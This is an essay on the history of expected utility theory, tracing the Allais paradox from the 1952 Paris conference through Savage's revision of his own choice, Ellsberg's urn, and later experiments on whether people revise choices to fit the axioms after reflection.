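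The proceedings, which Mongin quotes at length, show that the two sides disagreed little about behaviour. Marschak opened by distinguishing the theory's descriptive use from its normative use. He found it "too rigid" as a description and thought it would have to allow for preferences that vary at random. Savage introduced his axioms as principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene", and said only that real behaviour sometimes agrees with them. When Allais remarked that Savage freely conceded that the theory did not apply to real men, Savage did not object.

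Samuelson said more bluntly that the hypothesis was "rather insignificant" as an explanation of "the behaviour of real men on our planet". He gave up the claim that it was empirically valid and offered to defend its normative interest. Only Friedman made a sustained attempt to turn the discussion to empirical generalisations. His paper mostly repeated the 1948 work on insurance and lotteries and drew a few terse comments.

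Allais was pleased. He said that they now had a well-posed problem, whether a rational man should behave according to the hypothesis, and that the problem lay "here and nowhere else".

Morlat offered a counterexample during the discussion of Allais's and Samuelson's papers. It has two pairs of gambles, with prizes in francs:

| | Death by guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
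|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| Gamble B | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Gamble C | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| Gamble D | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Morlat had asked many people, and reported that many who were considered reasonable preferred A to B but D to C. He explained that the risks of death in C and D seem very similar, and a survivor would be far richer with D. He did not find this position unreasonable.

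It conflicts with expected utility because the difference between the two gambles is the same in both pairs. Moving from A to B, or from C to D, turns a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 francs into a 1 per cent chance of death, and a 50 per cent chance of 2,000 francs into a 50 per cent chance of a million. Preferring A to B requires

0.01 u(1,000) + 0.50 u(2,000) > 0.01 u(death) + 0.50 u(1,000,000)

and preferring D to C requires the reverse.

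None of the four gambles offers a sure prize, so a preference for certainty alone cannot explain the choices, although a 1 per cent chance of death is close to zero. Redescribing the outcomes to include regret is also less promising here than in Allais's example, because a person who dies cannot feel regret.

A defender of the theory could ask us to imagine a hundred people facing each choice. In both cases, if they all take the riskier gamble, on average one more person dies and fifty people get a million francs instead of 2,000. If that trade is not worth making in the first case, it seems not worth making in the second. Morlat could answer that he was asking one person about one life, and that someone with an even chance of dying has less reason to be careful about one more chance in a hundred. They again disagree about whether the other chances may affect the value of this one.

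Allais's gambles do not appear in the conference papers or the recorded discussions. Munier writes that Allais put them to several participants, and most historians think that Savage first heard them in private conversation outside the sessions. Allais published them in a long memoir that he worked on that summer. The editor printed it in the same volume as the proceedings, which led later readers to think that Allais had presented the gambles at the conference. Mongin suggests that Allais turned to examples because his more mathematical objections had failed to persuade Savage or Samuelson.

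### Allais's argument

In 1953 Allais published part of the memoir as an article in *Econometrica*. Mongin finds an argument in four steps there:

1. Expected utility theory is false of real people, and everyone now agrees that it is.
2. The remaining question is whether it is true of a rational person. Pointing out that the theory follows from axioms can't settle this, because the same question arises about the axioms.
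3. An abstract definition of rationality does not imply the theory.
4. Observing how rational people choose does not support it either.

The claim that everyone agreed was slightly exaggerated, since Friedman did not. Still, it shows that Allais did not need his gambles as evidence about ordinary behaviour. He meant them as an objection to expected utility as a standard of rationality, though economists later treated them mainly as a refutation of the theory as a prediction of behaviour.

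Allais directed his point about the axioms at economists such as Marschak, who had equated rational behaviour with satisfying them. He also rejected Marschak's other defence, that maximising expected utility is beneficial in the long run. According to Jallais and colleagues, he answered that most risky decisions are isolated events, to which the long run is irrelevant.

Allais's abstract definition had three parts. A rational person can put the options in order, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and respects stochastic dominance, which Allais called the axiom of absolute preference. These conditions leave room for many rules besides expected utility. For example, a very cautious person might multiply each dollar of prize money by the cube of the probability of winning at least that many dollars, and add up the results. A certain dollar then counts in full, a dollar with a 99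 per cent chance counts as about 97 cents, and a dollar with a 10 per cent chance counts as a tenth of a cent. The Allais gambles come out as follows:

Gamble 1: 500,000 × 1³ = 500,000

Gamble 2: 500,000 × 0.99³ + 2,000,000 × 0.10³ ≈ 487,150

Gamble 3: 500,000 × 0.11³ ≈ 666

Gamble 4: 2,500,000 × 0.10³ = 2,500

This person picks 1 and 4. The rule gives a complete and transitive ranking, and any improvement in the chance of reaching some sum raises a gamble's value, so it never favours a dominated option. It even satisfies continuity. Independence is the only one of the four axioms it violates. (Economists later developed rules of this general kind under the name of rank-dependent utility.)

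Allais also argued that a cautious person might reasonably accept a lower average in return for less spread in how strongly they want the outcomes. Defenders of the theory can accommodate some of this, since the traveller who takes Oslo over a coin toss between Rome and home avoids that kind of spread and still maximises expected utility. They can't accommodate the cube rule this way, because someone who follows it chooses 1 and 4.

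They could also object that Allais's definition is as much a stipulation as theirs. It is weaker, but that doesn't make it the correct account of rationality. Mongin conjectures that Allais added what he called an "experimental definition" of rationality because he expected this objection. Under this definition, one observes how "men whom one has reason in other respects to believe act rationally" choose, rather than deciding in advance what a rational person does. Allais had in mind people of high scientific standing who knew probability theory well. Some of them picked 1 and 4, and he challenged his opponents to show that these people were irrational.

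Jallais and colleagues trace this kind of appeal back to the eighteenth century. Daniel Bernoulli supported his rule partly by arguing that it matched how sensible merchants insured their cargoes. Condorcet replied in 1784 that Bernoulli had misdescribed them, because a reasonable merchant first wants to be nearly certain of not losing everything and only then considers the gain. Allais likewise observed that prudent businessmen seem to balance the likely gain against the probability of a loss above some limit. When the Algerian mining authorities asked for his advice on exploration, he recommended a compromise between the expected gain and the probability of ruin.

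Jallais and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the appeal to experts. Choosing whom to observe already requires a view about who is rational. And experts may owe their success to luck or to other skills, in which case it is little evidence that they handle risk well. In the Allais gambles, even an expert's first answer may also be a mistake, as Savage's was by his own standard, so the choice counts against the theory only if the expert stands by it after reflection.

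### Permitted or required?

Allais didn't clearly separate the weak conclusion that a rational person may depart from expected utility from the strong conclusion that rationality requires doing so in some circumstances.

The weak conclusion was enough to answer Samuelson, who had claimed in Paris that the axioms follow from the very notion of rationality under risk. Answering him requires only a good reason for picking gambles 1 and 4 that involves no mistake. Allais offered two such reasons: gamble 1 guarantees a large sum, and the value of a chance may depend on the other chances that come with it. Mongin compares these reasons to the shape of a utility curve. Economists call it neither rational nor irrational to value a second million less than the first, and they could treat a special concern for certainty the same way.

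This comparison is fair only if consistency does not itself require independence, which is the point in dispute. But it does shift the burden of proof to those who call a concern for certainty irrational. They need an argument for independence, and Samuelson's relies on a step that Allais rejected.

The strong conclusion needs a further argument, because a reason that permits one choice doesn't forbid the alternatives. Mongin finds that argument in Allais's description of rational people, as well as rational choices. On this reading, a rational person makes particular choices according to general rules that he or she is prepared to defend. Suppose a cautious person has adopted the rule "Never give up a certain fortune for a gamble that could leave me with nothing; otherwise go for the higher average payoff." This rule requires Gambles 1 and 4. A person who holds it but picks 1 and 3, as the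 theory allows, has broken their own rule.

Allais leaned towards the strong conclusion, writing that some implications of independence can be "entirely irrational in some psychological situations", and gave a very prudent person as his example. But Jallais and colleagues quote a passage from the memoir in which he says that no rule of conduct is more rational than another. If so, a rational person may follow the cautious rule or expected utility, but need not follow either.

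The two statements are compatible if the requirement depends on which rule a person has adopted. The strong conclusion then applies only to people who hold a rule like the cautious one, and gives nobody else a reason to pick 1 and 4. Savage's defence of the sure-thing principle is limited in the same way, because it applies only to people who accept the principle. Someone who finds both rules attractive has to give one up, and Allais's argument doesn't show which one.

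### Did economists retreat to the norm?

Some historians think economists first proposed expected utility as a description of behaviour, then retreated to defending it as a standard of rationality when Allais produced counterexamples. Mongin attributes this story of a "normative retreat" to Guala and to Jallais, Pradier and Teira. The last three write that Savage moved from a positive to a normative understanding of the theory after Allais tested him. Mongin rejects the story and says Moscati does too.

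The dates support Mongin and Moscati. Marschak's symposium paper, which Jallais and colleagues discuss as one of two responses to Allais, came two years before the Paris conference. Samuelson had no descriptive position to retreat from, because he opposed the theory until Savage convinced him of a claim about what a sane person would prefer, and in Paris he called the theory insignificant as an account of behaviour.

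Jallais and colleagues also say the Americans chose to set the normative question aside. They cite Samuelson's remark in Paris that one can't argue about axioms from a purely deductive point of view, any more than about tastes. But the remark concerns only deduction, and in the same paper Samuelson offered an argument for independence and said he was defending the theory's normative interest.

Economists took up the normative reading for reasons unrelated to failed predictions. *Uncertainty goes mainstream* describes how researchers at the Cowles Commission, the institute where Marschak worked, promoted axioms of rational choice as part of a wider effort to make economics more mathematical. Savage wanted to extend logic to decisions under uncertainty. The article also says that observed choices between lotteries could test the theory, so the normative programme did not exclude an interest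 in behaviour.

The best evidence for a retreat is that Savage's reasons for accepting the theory changed between 1948 and 1954. Moscati traces the change to the letters of 1950, and Savage's Paris paper already presented the axioms as principles of conduct. But in his 1952 article with Friedman, Savage still used the appeal of the axioms to support a prediction. His reasons seem to have changed gradually, starting well before he saw Allais's gambles. The gambles therefore can't have been the original cause, though Allais may have pushed him further.

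In 1952 there was little experimental evidence against expected utility theory. Mosteller and Nogee had published mildly encouraging results the year before, and according to Mongin the first rigorous experiments based on Allais's counterexamples came in the early 1960s. Marschak and Samuelson gave up the descriptive claim before those experiments were run. The originators of the normative reading did not adopt it to protect the theory from the experiments, but a later generation could still have used it that way.

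## Savage's revision of his own choice

Savage already saw his axioms as principles of conduct when he first considered Allais's gambles, yet he picked Gambles 1 and 4, which violated one of his own postulates. He later switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and explained why in two pages of *The Foundations of Statistics* that became a classic reply to Allais.

### What happened in Paris

*Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) gives the usual version of the story, in which Allais put the two choices to Savage during a lunch break at the May 1952 conference.

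Some of this is uncertain because the published discussions never mention the gambles. Mongin says only that Allais put one or several choice problems to Savage on the fringes of the conference. Jallais and Pradier think the famous problem was among them and that Allais probably had not circulated it earlier, although he sometimes suggested he had.

Savage's book confirms what he chose, but not when or where. He credits the example to Allais and writes that he "immediately expressed preference" for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. Savage changed Allais's prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs to $500,000 and $2.5 million. Dietrich and colleagues suggest multiplying the dollar amounts by ten to approximate their 2020 value.

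Allais stated the gambles as lists of prizes and probabilities, and Savage later added the lottery tickets. Strictly speaking, then, Savage's first answers contradicted the expected utility formula. P2 is about acts and states, so connecting his answers to it takes a further step, which critics later attacked.

### A standard and a crude prediction

Savage compared the two readings of his postulates, as a prediction and as a test of consistency, to two readings of logic. As a psychological theory, logic predicts that people who believe certain propositions will also believe whatever follows from them. We rely on this prediction every day, but it is only roughly true. People make mistakes, and anyone who fully satisfied it could state the ten-thousandth decimal of π on demand. Savage thought logic was mainly valuable for finding inconsistencies in our beliefs.

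Savage thought his postulates could serve as "a crude and shallow empirical theory" of how people decide, useful in limited domains, and that everyone relies on parts of it to predict what others will do. He admitted that people often flagrantly depart from it, but replied that everyone had learned from physics not to reject a theory altogether because it isn't absolutely true. His main use for the postulates was "to police my own decisions for consistency".

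Savage's first answers to Allais were one more error for the theory as a crude prediction of behaviour. They were a bigger problem for it as a standard of rational choice, because it was meant to correct his own choices. He wrote that anyone who still holds preferences that conflict with the sure-thing principle "after thorough deliberation" must abandon or modify the principle. He added that Daniel Bernoulli had been in a similar position when he gave up ranking gambles by their average payoff.

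Savage thought that people must settle each such conflict by reflection, and that deduction will seldom help. Mongin identifies this as what moral philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which we test a principle against our judgements about cases and revise whichever seems less secure. If Savage had still preferred Gambles 1 and 4 after reflection, by his own method he would have had to change his theory.

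### The argument from the tickets

Savage changed his mind by turning to the lottery with a hundred tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

His reasoning went like this:

1. If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference which gamble he chose, in either situation. So he can delete the last column.
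2. On the remaining eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is the same as Gamble 4. The two situations are now "exactly parallel".
3. Both therefore depend on whether he would give up "an outright gift of $500,000" for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million.
4. Consulting his "purely personal taste", he finds that he would keep the gift.
5. So he prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and, contrary to his first reaction, Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

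Savage thought that the third step had "a claim to universality, or objectivity". He made no such claim for the fourth, and someone more willing to take risks could follow the same steps and choose Gambles 2 and 4. He also admitted that he still felt an "intuitive attraction" to his original choices.

Allais could object to the third step by saying, as he had to Samuelson, that the other 89 tickets still matter. Gamble 3 offers only an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, and deleting the losing tickets makes the prize look certain. He considered the first pair of choices sound for a prudent person. According to Mongin, he also seems to have thought that a rational person reflects enough before a decision that he will not change his mind later, even when an opponent argues with him, and Allais gave himself as an example.

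The ticket argument also works in reverse. If we start with Gambles 3 and 4 as Allais stated them, Gamble 4 seems clearly better, because ten chances in a hundred are nearly as good as eleven and the prize is five times as large. The two situations are parallel, so we should also prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 1, and our liking for Gamble 1 was mistaken. This argument uses the same table and principle as Savage's. The principle required him to change one of his choices, but he chose which one by asking himself about the gift.

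### Hagen's table

In 1972 the economist Ole Hagen pointed out that other ticket tables also fit Allais's probabilities. Mongin gives an example in which the ten winning tickets of Gamble 4 are numbers 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
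| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | nothing | nothing | $2,500,000 |

Gamble 4 still gives a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, but Gambles 3 and 4 now pay the same only on tickets 12 to 90. If we delete those tickets, Gamble 3 wins on tickets 1 to 11 and Gamble 4 wins on tickets 91 to 100. This does not match the choice between Gambles 1 and 2, so the sure-thing principle no longer connects the two situations.

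A person can therefore make the Allais choices on this table without violating the principle. Suppose that someone compares gambles ticket by ticket and, on each ticket, feels a pull towards the gamble that pays more. The pull of $500,000 over nothing is 11, that of $2.5 million over nothing is 13, and that of $2.5 million over $500,000 is only 1. The person adds up the pulls on all hundred tickets and follows the larger total:

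| Choice | Pull towards the first | Pull towards the second | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 or Gamble 2 | 1 × 11 = 11 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Gamble 1 |
| Gamble 3 or Gamble 4, Savage's table | 1 × 11 = 11 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Gamble 3 |
| Gamble 3 or Gamble 4, Hagen's table | 11 × 11 = 121 | 10 × 13 = 130 | Gamble 4 |

Tickets that pay the same under both gambles have no pull, so this person always obeys the sure-thing principle. (Regret theory compares options in much this way.) But the person violates transitivity. They prefer Hagen's version of Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and Gamble 3 to Savage's version of Gamble 4, yet they are indifferent between the two versions, since each has ten tickets with a pull of 13.

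Mongin calls Savage's reasoning "specious" because it depends on a convenient table. This seems too harsh. If only the probabilities of the prizes matter, the two versions of Gamble 4 are equally good, and anyone who prefers Gamble 3 to one must, by transitivity, prefer it to the other. Savage could then use whichever table made the comparison easiest. But he needed the assumption that only the probabilities matter, as Samuelson had, and the argument from the tickets doesn't support it. Dietrich and colleagues say he treated it as self-evident.

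Allais took up Hagen's point in 1979, but it fits poorly with what he had written in 1953. His abstract definition of rationality required a person to rank all the options and to respect stochastic dominance. Two gambles that give the same prizes with the same probabilities each do at least as well as the other at every level of payoff, so under this definition they must be equally good. To escape Savage's conclusion, Allais therefore had to reject the sure-thing principle itself rather than change the table.

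### Reasoning about gambles, not axioms

Believing that my preferences should be consistent does not create or remove a preference. Yet John Broome noticed in his later book *Rationality Through Reasoning* that many writers on rationality set out requirements, such as transitive preferences, and seem to assume that anyone who believes in a requirement can reason their way to satisfying it. On Broome's account, a person reasons by starting from attitudes they already have and forming a new one, following a rule that seems right to them, so reasoning of this kind can add a preference but can't remove one.

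Dietrich and colleagues use this account to reconstruct Savage's change of mind in four stages:

- He comes to the ticket table with his first reactions, including a preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3.
- Looking at the table, he finds that he would rather have Gamble 3 on the assumption that one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up. On the assumption that one of the others comes up, he is indifferent, because both gambles pay nothing. He also believes that one of tickets 1 to 11 might come up.
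- From these attitudes he concludes: so, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.
- He now has two contradictory preferences, and the older one fades away.

Dietrich and colleagues explain the last stage, which is not reasoning, with Savage's remarks on transitivity. Savage wrote that when he notices that he prefers f to g, g to h and h to f, he feels much the same discomfort as when he notices that his beliefs contradict each other. When he compares the three preferences, he finds that at least one of them is not really a preference, "at any rate not any more".

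Savage never uses the premise that rationality requires P2. He was trying to decide whether to keep P2 after Allais's challenge, so using that premise would have meant assuming the answer. He also could not have used it to decide which of his two choices to give up, because P2 only rules out combinations of preferences. He reached a definite preference for Gamble 3 by thinking about the tickets and the prizes.

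In the third stage of his reasoning, Savage uses the sure-thing principle as a rule of inference. Dietrich and colleagues think the rule clearly seemed right to Savage, but it didn't seem right to Allais, who had rejected Samuelson's version of the same step in Paris. Savage's reasoning is not circular, but it can persuade only people who already find that step natural.

### In what sense was it an error?

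Savage said that by reversing his preference he had "corrected an error". He knew this was an odd thing to say about a matter of taste, so he gave an example. In it, a man's new car costs $2,134.56, and adding a radio would raise the bill to $2,228.41. He is inclined to add it, because the extra cost seems tiny beside the price of the car. Then he asks himself whether he would pay $93.85 for a radio if the car were already his. He is sure that he wouldn't, and concludes that his first inclination was mistaken.

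It isn't obvious why the second thought should overrule the first. The price of the radio looks small compared with the price of a car and large compared with spending nothing. Dietrich and colleagues observe that, similarly, the difference between an 89 and a 90 per cent chance of missing a fortune looks small, while the difference between no chance and a 1 per cent chance looks large. Savage assumed that people are not sensitive enough in the first kind of comparison, but they may instead be too sensitive in the second. In that case, the man makes a mistake when he refuses to spend $93.85 on a radio he would enjoy.

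Someone who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853 instead of 26,843 has failed to follow a rule they were trying to follow. Dietrich and colleagues find no such error in Savage's first response. He knew all the prizes and probabilities, had not misread them, and did not act against his own better judgement. They conclude that he trusted the preference he formed with the ticket table because he approved of that way of looking at the problem. His approval is understandable, because his whole theory is about acts that give different consequences in different states. But other people need not share it, so Dietrich and colleagues deny that the episode supports policies meant to correct the public's errors.

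Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, challenges the idea of an error more fundamentally. He says that Savage's argument relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. Many people had thought experiments on how people choose were irrelevant to the argument because it was normative. Shafer proposes that people construct their preferences and probabilities, as well as the "small worlds" in which they make these judgements.

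"Small world" is Savage's term for a simplified version of a decision. He knew that nobody can plan a whole life in advance, and he thought that even a picnic was beyond human power to plan that thoroughly, so we have to reason about a few states and acts at a time. Savage admitted that he could not give criteria for selecting a small world and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. Shafer concludes that an expected utility analysis is only an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance and may or may not be convincing.

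If preferences are constructed, Savage may have had no settled preference between Gambles 3 and 4 before he thought about them. He built one preference from the list of probabilities and another from the tickets. A defender of his theory could reply that people can still be required to build their preferences consistently, just as the rules of grammar apply to a sentence that nobody has said before. This reply supports consistency as a standard, but it doesn't show that Savage had preferred Gamble 3 all along. Shafer's point about analogy is weaker here because Allais's problem is already a game of chance. The analogy with a game of chance needs more defence when the decision is something like choosing a cancer treatment.

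### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, published problems that test the sure-thing principle without stating all the probabilities. In the best known, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
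| On black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| On red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| On black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know that 30 balls are red, while there may be no black ones. They would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow, because they know that 60 balls win. But the first two bets pay the same on yellow, and so do the last two. If we delete the yellow column, as Savage deleted tickets 12 to 100, the two choices become identical.

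No probabilities can fit both preferences. Write P(red), P(black) and P(yellow) for the person's probabilities. The first preference requires

P(red) > P(black)

and the second requires

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

which means that P(black) is greater than P(red). In the Allais gambles the probabilities are known and no utility function fits. Here there are only two outcomes, so the shape of the utility function doesn't matter, and the trouble lies in the probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses the two problems in this spirit, to show what Savage's axioms imply and not to dismiss them. Hagen's objection has no force against the urn, because the colours are part of the problem and nobody has to decide which prizes share a ticket.

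Savage had revised his earlier choice, but Ellsberg reported that when he tested Savage in February 1958, Savage was among those who violated the axioms deliberately. Savage doesn't deny this in his surviving letters, now at Yale University. In March 1962 the statistician Bruno de Finetti asked him whether he had read Ellsberg's claim. Savage replied that Ellsberg was intelligent but "quite blind about certain aspects" of the subject. He felt there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say, and found it very difficult to clear his own head about it.

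Two months later Savage told William Fellner, an economist at Yale who had made a similar criticism, that Ellsberg's ideas did not seem to advance his own normative purpose. But in June 1963 he conceded to Fellner that his assumptions were "unsatisfactory to me in certain ways", though still almost the best he could propose. In July he added that he trusted he "would not be blind to a better system". He had already told de Finetti, in September 1961, that he could give only a very imprecise probability to some serious events, such as total war in the near future.

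Savage never published a reply to Ellsberg. He was then trying to persuade statisticians to use exact personal probabilities, so he had a reason to avoid the subject, and we can't infer from his silence whether he thought the objection succeeded. His letters show that he was less confident than he had been in answering Allais. In 1954 he had written that a conflict that survives deliberation forces a person to change the principle. In 1963 he wanted to see a better mathematical theory before he gave up his own. That is a sensible policy for a theorist but a weaker test of the principle, because a person can have a good objection without having a replacement.

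### What one reversal can establish

Savage's reversal shows that a person can meet the standard to a limited extent. He brought his choices into line with the sure-thing principle through reasoning he accepted. But he did so for only one pair of choices, after Allais had presented it to him, and with a table designed to make the principle easy to apply. His account gives no reason to think that he would have noticed another conflict without help.

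The reversal gives much less support to the authority of the principle. It removed an objection to Savage's own acceptance of the principle, since by his own rule he would have had to change it if he had stood by Gambles 1 and 4. For anyone else, the reversal is the testimony of one expert with a theory to defend. Allais was also an expert, and his refusal to change his mind is evidence against the principle if Savage's reversal is evidence for it.

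The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues quote, accepts that rationality may vary from person to person in this way. He calls behaviour rational for someone who does not want to change it after seeing it analysed. By that definition, choosing Gambles 1 and 4 was irrational for Savage and rational for Allais. Experimenters later tested how many people would change their choices after hearing Savage's argument, but Savage claimed more than that it would persuade most people. To justify a universal claim, he needed to show what people have overlooked if they understand the ticket table and still prefer Gambles 1 and 4.

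## Do people accept the axioms after reflection?

Gilboa's definition of rationality suggests an experiment in which we show people an analysis of their choices and ask what they want to change. According to Dietrich and colleagues, Gilboa would have decision theorists "preach" expected utility theory, and would count it as a successful normative theory if people found it convincing and wished to revise their choices. Allais's "experimental definition" of rationality also makes evidence about people relevant to the standard of rational choice.

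Someone who picks Gambles 1 and 4 and then reads about the sure-thing principle can switch one of the choices, reject the principle, or do neither. Switching is some evidence for the principle, and rejecting it is some evidence against it. People often do neither, which could mean several things.

### Arguing with the subjects

After the Paris conference, Allais ran a more systematic poll, mainly of decision theorists but also of his students at the École des Mines, an elite engineering school. Mongin doubts that a reputation for theory or passing an exam is a good sign of rationality. He would rather identify the rational subjects during the experiment. All subjects would make choices, score some general rules and then choose again. They would count as rational if their final choices agreed with the rules they had endorsed.

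In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tried something similar with 38 business people. He tested independence with a variant of the Allais gambles. After choosing, his subjects read two written answers that supposedly came from other participants. One justified choosing Gambles 2 and 4 by a version of independence, and the other justified choosing Gambles 1 and 4 by the value of certainty. Subjects wrote down which answer they favoured and why. MacCrimmon repeated the procedure twice with small variations and then interviewed everyone. During the interviews, subjects moved towards independence.

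Mongin points out that an interviewer who thinks he is only explaining an argument may seem to recommend it. MacCrimmon also didn't report how many of the people who changed their minds had made their choices consistent with their reasons.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used a second round of choices instead of an interview. After the first round, subjects who had obeyed the independence axiom read Allais's argument against it, and those who had violated it read Savage's argument for it. In the second round, 17 of the 29 subjects made the Allais choices, which violate the axiom.

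Slovic and Tversky then asked 39 new subjects to score both arguments before making any choices. According to Mongin, these subjects tended to give Allais's argument the higher marks but clearly chose in line with expected utility. Inertia may explain why the choices differed between the two experiments, since only the first group had earlier answers to defend, but it can't explain why the second group chose against the argument they had scored more highly. Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion.

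In 1974, Herbert Moskowitz let subjects discuss the arguments with one another between two rounds of choices. Their choices moved towards expected utility, but a significant proportion of subjects kept the Allais choices.

In 1979 MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked 19 people to make a long series of choices and then score general rules from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Some of the rules were axioms, and one recommended preferring certainty in some circumstances. In one set of problems, both chances of winning shrank by the same factor, as when someone chooses between $500,000 for certain and the lottery L, and then between an 11 per cent chance of each. Twelve people clearly violated expected utility on these problems, and they scored the certainty rule notably higher than the axioms. The three who never violated it scored the axioms very slightly higher.

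This apparent modest agreement between principles and choices disappeared on problems of Allais's own type. Even the ten people whose choices all fit expected utility preferred the certainty rule on average. Rules that contradict each other received average marks above 5, which suggests that people tend to approve of any rule that sounds sensible. MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that many careful and intelligent people violate some of the axioms even on reflection.

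All these samples were small, and Slovic and Tversky's subjects chose between imaginary sums. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments with real payments confirmed Slovic and Tversky's result. In one of these, at the University of Osnabrück, 60 of 147 subjects violated the sure-thing principle at first, and 32 of those 60 obeyed the principle after reading Savage's argument. But 31 of the 87 who had obeyed it at first switched to the Allais choices after reading Allais's argument, so the overall share of subjects violating the principle stayed at about 40 per cent.

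However, the kind of violation changed. At first, roughly as many people made the opposite choices (the equivalent of Gambles 2 and 3) as the Allais choices (the equivalent of Gambles 1 and 4). Afterwards, 50 made the Allais choices and only 11 made the opposite ones. Half of the 32 people persuaded by Savage's argument had made the opposite choices, for which nobody has proposed a good reason. This fits the view that some violations are mistakes and others have a reason behind them.

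### Choosing an axiom before choosing a lottery

Someone who reads an argument against their choice may change it just because the experimenter seems to be an authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by letting people commit to an axiom first, so that any conflict would be between two of their own decisions. Their 110 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

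In the first of the experiment's three stages, subjects decided whether they wanted a rule to choose for them. The transitivity rule, for example, would pick lottery A over lottery C for subjects who preferred A to B and B to C. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so subjects did not know which lotteries the rule would apply to, only that the prizes lay between $0 and $30.

In the second stage, subjects chose between lotteries that earlier experimenters had used to produce violations. In the third, they saw each rule they had selected, alongside any of their choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions, original or revised, could determine what they earned.

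Suppose someone selects the rule that whoever picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. (Economists call this rule the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom.) The person chooses among a 20 per cent chance of $10, a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, and picks the chance of $10. Without the $7 lottery, the same person picks the chance of $6. The screen then shows both choices beside the rule.

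Nielsen and Rehbeck tested six conditions: independence, transitivity, stochastic dominance, the rule just described, consistency and branch independence. Consistency requires that someone who picks A over B always does so. Branch independence requires that when two lotteries share a part, replacing it with the same new part in both leaves their ranking unchanged. The Allais choices violate branch independence directly, because the two pairs of gambles differ only in the part that both gambles in a pair share.

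Between 82 and 90 per cent of subjects selected each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, to find out whether people would accept any rule put to them. One of these opposites, for example, had someone who prefers A to B and B to C pick C over A. On average, only 11 per cent of subjects selected the opposite rules.

Subjects who selected a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke the rules they had selected 30 per cent of the time and those they had declined 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three-quarters of those who selected independence violated it at least once. These results are direct evidence against the premise Friedman and Savage needed in 1952, that people rarely act against principles they believe they would not deliberately violate. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked problems likely to cause violations, so the figures don't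 measure how often people break the rules in ordinary life. But if accepting a principle guided choice, people who accepted it should still have broken it less often than people who did not.

When subjects saw the conflicts, they responded as follows:

| Condition | Number of violations | Left both unchanged | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
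| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 8% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
| All six | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| The six opposites | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, though they don't claim this of violations in general. The evidence is strong for transitivity and for irrelevant alternatives, where subjects changed their choices far more often than they dropped the rule. It is weaker for independence, where subjects changed their choices in only about a third of the conflicts and left nearly half unresolved. Nobody dropped branch independence, but subjects violated it only 22 times.

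Hardly any theorist defends choosing a dominated lottery, and subjects selected stochastic dominance more often than any other rule. Yet in 70 per cent of the cases where their choices conflicted with it, they either left everything unchanged or gave up the rule. Many of them probably didn't see why their choice broke it. If so, we can't assume that people who stood by their violations of independence had understood that axiom and rejected it.

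### When people revise to fit an absurd rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the experiment online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite. Under the opposite rule, someone who prefers A to B should prefer a mixture containing B to an otherwise identical mixture containing A. This time 75 per cent selected independence and 25 per cent its opposite. As before, people who selected independence broke it about as often as people who did not.

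People made almost the same revisions for both rules. When their choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices in 31 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 24 per cent. When their choices conflicted with the opposite rule, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent. Changing a choice to fit independence may therefore mean no more than changing one to fit a rule that makes no sense.

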